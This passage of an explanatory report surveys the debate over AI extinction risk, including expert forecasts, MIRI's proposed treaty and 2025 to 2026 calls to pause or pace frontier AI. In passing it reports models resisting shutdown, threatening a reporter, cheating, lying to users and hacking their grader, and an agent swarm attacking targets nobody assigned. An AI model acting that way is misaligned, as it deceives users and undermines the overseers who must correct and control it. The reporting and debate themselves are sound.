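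The groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. This question covered a broader set of bad outcomes, but the forecasts suggest that the sceptics did not think AI was harmless. They expected change to come more slowly, which would give people more time to respond.

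The two groups also disagreed about who has the burden of proof, according to Best of AI's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), a summary of Vox's report. A sceptic may think that predicting human extinction this century is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. A concerned person may reply that building something smarter than ourselves is dangerous by default, so those who expect it to go well should supply the evidence. More facts about AI will not settle which starting point is right, at least until the facts become overwhelming.

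The study had only 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed strongly. The groups also differed in profession, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from being a forecaster instead of a specialist. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a peer-reviewed version of the study, appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

More importantly, the study compared people who believed in the danger with people who doubted it, rather than optimists with pessimists. Christiano and Yudkowsky would both have belonged in the concerned group, so their dispute about the first critical try would have been an argument within it.

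An older survey of 44 people working on AI risk comes closer to comparing optimists with pessimists. According to the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, MIRI's staff gave much higher estimates than the others. All the participants had chosen to work on the problem, so MIRI's higher estimates probably reflect greater pessimism about the solutions at least as much as greater fear of superintelligence.

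### What little the surveys say about tractability

The same survey is also one of the few that included a direct question about research. Participants estimated how likely humanity was to lose much of the value of its future because it had not done enough technical safety research, and how likely it was to do so because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. A participant who gave a much lower answer to the first question presumably thinks that more research would not have helped in many of the disasters.

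Grace's team came closest to the subject in 2023, when it asked questions based on Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", a fair description of the alignment problem. Of the respondents, 54 percent called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

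The answer "harder than other problems in AI" doesn't settle the main dispute, because an optimist and Yudkowsky could both give it. The optimist could expect researchers to solve this problem as they have solved many other hard problems in AI. Yudkowsky thinks it is hard because researchers won't get a second try.

Grace's team also asked whether users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a typical advanced AI system's choices. The researchers were more clearly doubtful about this narrower task, with 61 percent calling it unlikely or very unlikely and 20 percent calling it likely or very likely. If they are right, developers will have trouble checking whether a well-behaved system has the goals they intended. Alignment could still succeed, because developers might be able to test a system reliably without understanding all its reasons.

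*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares risks with and without countermeasures. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. They thought 18 of the 24 would each have more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if people carried on as usual. With pragmatic precautions, they thought only five would, including dangerous AI capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

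This is less encouraging for optimists than it looks, because the experts were judging a much smaller disaster than extinction. More than a million deaths counted as a catastrophe, and so did more than $100 billion in losses, which a single hurricane can cause. The number of risks above 10 percent also shows little about how far each one fell, since a drop from 11 to 9 percent would remove a risk from the count. Precautions that prevent a costly cyberattack might do nothing about a superintelligence that deceives its makers.

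The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked how the danger depends on the speed of AI progress, which bears on whether slowing down would help. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey that May and June, the median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow until 2030, and a 10 percent chance if it was rapid. Both the more and the less worried forecasters reasoned that rapid progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

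This does not show that a slowdown would cut the risk by four-fifths. Progress might be slow because AI turned out to be hard to improve, which would make the technology safer in ways that a law could not. The forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and lead governments to act before a tenth of humanity died.

Most estimates of P(doom) don't show these beliefs, because people make different assumptions about what everyone else will do. One reader of Hanania pointed out that some people may give a low number because they expect governments to ban or restrict AI. A person who thinks alignment is hopeless but expects a worldwide halt could give the same answer as someone who thinks alignment is easy. Kestin and Soares partly avoided this problem by telling their audience to assume that companies could continue largely unimpeded.

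A better survey would ask each person for three estimates of the risk of extinction: if companies continue as they are, if society spends ten times as much on safety research, and if governments enforce a 20-year halt. Comparing the second and third estimates with the first would show how much each person expects the extra research and the halt to change the risk. The statement's signers would be good respondents because they have already said that the risk deserves attention.

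## 2025 and 2026: calls to prohibit or slow superintelligence

Nobody has put those three questions to the statement's signers, but some of them showed part of their answers by what they did next. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked people to support a ban on superintelligence, and the heads of the three laboratories did not sign. Less than a year later, the same three men backed a slower pace for the most capable AI, though they meant much less by this than the pessimists did.

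### The argument of the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Soares explained the title to Yascha Mounk, in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. If anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, he said, the most likely outcome is that everybody on the planet dies. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers grow an AI system instead of writing it. An automatic process tunes trillions of numbers, trillions of times. People understand the process but not the machine that comes out of it.
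2. When the machine does something nobody wanted, they can't find the faulty line of code and correct it, because there isn't one.
3. For the same reason, they can't give it a goal of their choosing. As it gets better at long tasks, it also gets better at pursuing whatever goals it has.
4. An AI far more capable than people could take power from them permanently. It might kill them to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.
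5. The hardest alignment problems probably appear only at that level, where nobody can recover from a mistake.

Soares made the points about growing and debugging to Mounk. The others come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper by MIRI researchers who start from the conclusion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The paper quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as limiting their claim to AI built with "anything remotely like current techniques", so they still do not say that alignment is impossible.

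Most of this had already appeared in *AGI Ruin*, but in 2022 Yudkowsky had to argue mainly from theory and from human evolution. By 2025 Soares could cite a chatbot that had threatened a reporter and models that had tried to avoid being shut down, although he admitted that the shutdown cases came from "somewhat contrived lab conditions". Scher and colleagues add that current models cheat on tasks and lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts. They argue that if developers can't solve these easier problems, we should not expect them to solve the harder ones in time.

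Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave the reply that optimists who accept the stakes usually give, though he did not mention the book. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and believes people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

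The remark about dice does not really answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who also believe people can change the odds, by not building superintelligence. The reply is stronger on learning. Scher and colleagues see a model that cheats as evidence of failure, but it also gives Amodei's researchers a real fault to study and repair. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz granted that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complained that Amodei asserted, without much argument, that the same care would be enough for far more capable ones. This is still the dispute about the first critical try, though both sides now have better examples.

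### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI had been calling for an international halt since 2024, and Scher and colleagues worked out what one might involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, and the coalition would try to bring in every other country. It would ban any new training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

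The ban would begin at only a hundredth of the computing power at which California's SB 1047 would have applied. It would have prevented the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

The coalition would also have to find the world's AI chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A small group with 16 hidden H100s could therefore reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴.

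Better algorithms would slowly undermine this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁶ operations to train today. After *t* years it would take

10²⁶ / 3*ᵗ*,

which falls below 10²⁴ after about 4.2 years and below 10²² after about 8.4. By then, somebody could train it in a week on 16 chips. This is why the treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, a step its authors call controversial and "normally a bad idea". They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so inspectors could interview them and rely on whistleblowers. Against countries that broke the rules, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt their projects by other means.

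The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and agree on methods that work, and when the world has strong controls on misuse. They admit that under the treaty, the world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and authoritarian governments would gain openings. They argue that without the treaty, between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence.

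Their case relies partly on the 2023 statement, which they cite as evidence of a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI is a serious threat. They also argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. But an optimist can agree with that and still reject the treaty if she expects research to bring the risk down to 2 percent. The case for the treaty also depends on a claim they say they "will not fully defend" in the paper, that developers are not on track to solve alignment. Their most persuasive argument for an undecided reader is that governments could end a long halt early if alignment proved easy, whereas nobody could undo a superintelligence.

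They grant optimists that the plan to have AI do the alignment research, which OpenAI's Superalignment team had pursued, "might work" if companies became much more cautious. But they don't think anyone should be confident enough to bet everyone's lives on it.

### The superintelligence statement and its signers

The superintelligence statement came out in October 2025, a month after the book. Its signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of the public signed, according to Scher and colleagues, who offered their treaty as one way to put the prohibition into practice.

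Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed both this statement and the 2023 statement. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed only the earlier one. The signature totals are not comparable, because the Future of Life Institute let the public sign and the Center for AI Safety did not.

By adding a prohibition, the coalition therefore lost the people who would have had to obey it. They may still have believed in the danger. Only a month before, Amodei had put the chance of things going really badly at 25 percent. In a later essay, he calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and people can build it safely. A laboratory head could also have refused to sign to protect his company's revenue, and his absence from the list does not show which reason he had.

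The condition about scientific consensus concerns tractability. An optimist who expects researchers to agree on safe methods within a few years could in principle sign, since she might not mind waiting. But she would have to accept that development stops until they agree, and Anthropic's whole strategy assumes that researchers find safe methods by building better models.

The condition about public support has little to do with alignment. People who mainly object to companies making this decision for everyone, as Lazar and his colleagues did in 2023, could sign because of it. Scher and colleagues likewise point out that people could support a halt because they fear unemployment, misuse or the concentration of power, even if they don't worry about misalignment. This is closer to Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreement than the 2023 statement was, because the signers agreed on what to do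 but could have different reasons.

### A dropped promise and a staff letter

Anthropic had come closer than the other laboratories to promising a halt under stated conditions. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, so pessimists could no longer point to a written rule under which the company would stop on its own. The revised policy still called for more safeguards as models crossed set thresholds, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

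By the summer the laboratories were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. At the end of July, employees of every leading American AI company published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, reports that more than 1,300 employees signed. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter from their official accounts, and on the same day Altman told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

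The signers included Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory, according to Insider.gr's *Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους* (in English, "AI will kill all humans"). Zhao's signature matters for Katja Grace's argument about thin ice because it made it harder for the other companies to point to Meta as a rival that did not see the danger.

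The letter's signers asked for the ability to slow down, but did not yet ask anyone to use it. They wrote that industry, government and society might need the option of buying time, and that competition made it hard for a company to act alone. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, thought governments should prepare in ways they would not regret if the fears turned out to be overblown. Someone who doubted a slowdown would ever be necessary could sign on those terms. Still, the employees who signed the letter had named a kind of remedy, which the 2023 statement's signers had carefully avoided doing.

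### Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios, in an interview reported in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before he received any of his shares. This makes it hard to accuse him of seeking publicity, as critics had accused the executives of doing in 2023.

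Evan Hubinger, who had signed the 2023 statement and still led alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what people there believed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought the risk from present models was low, but wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

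Both men accepted the stakes, and Hubinger openly admitted that he could promise little on tractability, yet he stayed. In Coxon's telling, people at Anthropic think no one else will act responsibly, so they must build it themselves despite the risk. This is a real example of Tan's saviour premium. Coxon was more hopeful that rivals would cooperate. He thought recent cyberattacks by AI had made agreements between American laboratories more realistic. He also thought preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models, but he did not think people were on track to do it. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he expected that people under pressure to race would start skipping steps.

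Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in the same week. A day later, he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion.

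In November he went further in a series of public lectures. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises him as saying that people should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to brake later when it matters most. He put the chance of a takeover at about 50 percent if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. His 2023 estimate of about 20 percent was for the world as he expected it to go, not for an all-out race. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrases him as also saying that progress in frontier algorithms should pause until security and alignment are ready. He put security first because a laboratory gains little by delaying a dangerous model if somebody steals it.

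Christiano's evidence supports the points that he and Yudkowsky each emphasised in their argument four years earlier. Christiano had predicted that researchers could study problems such as deception in systems too weak to be dangerous. They now can, because models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores. Yudkowsky had predicted that fixes for such behaviour would be shallow, and Christiano now reports that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano wrote in September that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. That conditional view is hard to distinguish from the book's. But he has not given up on research. As Wiblin noted, his main job is leading the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a backup plan for alignment in case today's methods fail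 completely.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

On 12 September, a few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was that in July a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

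He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

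Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators at once, regardless of what its rivals did, but the other steps depend on other people. Amodei also stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

He still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because nobody could have put the time to good use. Studying the alignment of the models available then, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This view of when a delay is worthwhile is coherent, but it implies slowing down when models are already close to being dangerous, and Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably tell when that is. They add that once a dangerous system exists, governments have to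 control its use as well as the training of new ones, which is much harder.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that Hassabis also expressed support. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding those abilities would not address Amodei's first worry, since a laboratory can use a model to build its successor without releasing it.

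OpenAI's position was also less settled than Altman's reply suggests. Pachocki, who had signed the staff letter, worried about losing control of AI but said OpenAI was pursuing recursive self-improvement as "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". The quotation appears in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*.

### China and the White House

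President Trump rejected the idea within days. He called the claim that AI would take over the world "a Hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Romero reported that he also said "whoever wins AI wins". Without the government, the companies could do little about the second step, because some forms of coordination between competitors face legal obstacles.

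The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The Center for AI Safety answered that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they often copy American models by training on their outputs (distillation). If two-thirds of Chinese progress depends on such copying, a six-month American delay would shrink the lead by about two months instead of six. Nobody has measured the share, and it could fall quickly if Chinese researchers had to work without new American models to copy.

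Amodei wanted to protect America's lead in AI during a slowdown. He backed restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic had argued earlier in the year that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI. But his third step needs China's cooperation, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his essay as an attempt to curb China's AI and shut it out of global governance. MIRI's treaty would also restrict chip exports, but mainly to countries that stay outside it, and China would help to run it. That gives China more reason to join, but it would give up the American lead that Amodei wants to keep.

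Amodei noted that by the end of November, a White House accord had recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators, and the Trump administration had arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### What changed by the end of November

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, which proposed five principles for a law. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and regulators could block models that posed an unacceptable risk. All leading companies would have embedded evaluators. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Regulators would stop a company from training or deploying models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA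 de frontera* pointed out that he gave no values for these thresholds.

The waiting period is meant to prevent runaway self-improvement. Suppose a laboratory takes 180 days to build its first model, and each new model halves the time needed for the next. Without waiting periods, the laboratory finishes its tenth model after about 360 days, leaving people almost no time to examine the later ones. With nine waits of 60 days, it needs about 900 days, and with nine waits of 90 days, about 1,170. A pessimist would reply that the rule limits how often models improve but not by how much, and that it takes only one model to cross the critical threshold. A pessimist would also doubt that 90 days of tests could expose a model that was hiding its goals.

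Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical account on a news aggregation site, reports that Anthropic had begun to follow a weaker version of the rule, with a wait of 14 days. In the example above, this brings the tenth model to about 486 days. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and planned to add more than 100 others.

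These are real sacrifices. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over Chinese models. But he presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and not all of his rivals followed. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

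The evaluators got less access than the essay had promised. Mowshowitz reported that the laboratories had let them in and were doing good things, but had not given them the full access an employee would have, partly to protect intellectual property. Amodei himself wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

Amodei also renewed a promise in a parenthesis: if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, whereas the 2023 scaling policy specified which tests would make the company pause, so an outsider could have checked. Mowshowitz saw no explanation of how Amodei would find out that he was wrong.

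Others found the plan too weak or too dangerous. Representative Greg Casar answered that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and promoted a bill he had written with Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei discussed aligning AI at length but said nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. He also repeated the 2023 charge of regulatory capture.

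### How far the strategies converged

The proposals of these two years differ most in what would have to happen before development could go on.

| Proposal | What would stop or slow down | What would let it continue |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | All development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| MIRI's draft treaty, late 2025 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | A long record of success in alignment, possibly after decades |
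| Staff letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not applicable |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Progress in frontier algorithms | Adequate security and alignment |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of new models to build their successors, and models whose safety lags behind | The end of a waiting period, and matching improvements in safety |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, 2026 | Superintelligent AI | Nothing, since the ban would be permanent |

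Optimists had moved a long way since 2023. Amodei, who had not signed that year's letter asking for a six-month pause, now wanted a regulator that could block the training of a model. His threshold rule could in principle produce the halt MIRI wanted. If the regulator demanded proof that a model would stay aligned at any level of ability, nobody could meet the standard, and training would stop. A rule that required only good results on current tests would barely affect companies. A pessimist and an optimist could therefore vote for the same law and then disagree about where to set the thresholds, because they disagree about how much safety the available methods can provide. They would also have to agree on how to measure ability, and AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in *ModelTalk* (Schneider) that nobody can measure the frontier. He nevertheless preferred "pacing" to "pause".

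Supporters of a halt also disagreed with one another. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but objected to activists who tell companies, employees and countries to stop even if nobody else does. According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks careful people should stay in the laboratories in case the global pause never comes. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that people who resign and raise the alarm obviously have an effect.

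Two people who both want a global pause can disagree about tactics because they disagree about the chance of surviving without one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a campaign for stopping unilaterally raises the chance of a global pause from 10 to 15 percent, and that people survive 80 percent of the time if the pause happens. Someone who thinks the chance of survival without a pause is 60 percent, and that the campaign would cut this to 55 percent because careful people would leave the laboratories, should oppose it, since the overall chance of survival would fall from 62 percent to about 59. Someone who thinks the chance without a pause is only 5 percent, and would fall to 4, should support the campaign, since the overall chance would rise from 12.5 percent to about 15.

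Some of the friction was personal. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Shapira in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?* that Yudkowsky's public behaviour damaged the cause. His old idea was that MIRI would build an AI to carry out a pivotal act, which she described as a planned coup.

Slowing down also leaves open where AI development should end up. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* described an argument in December among people in the laboratories about whether humans would eventually hand over control to AI systems. Jan Leike, who had signed the 2023 statement and now worked at Anthropic, rejected the idea. So did Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who hoped people could use well-aligned AI systems to monitor the others and keep any dangerous ones too weak to do serious harm. Mowshowitz thought every such arrangement would be unstable, and that the only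 real alternative to handing over control was not to build superintelligence. Barak agreed that people would lose control on the current path. His plan needed a cap on the rate of progress, but by Mowshowitz's account, Barak did not know a good way to set one.
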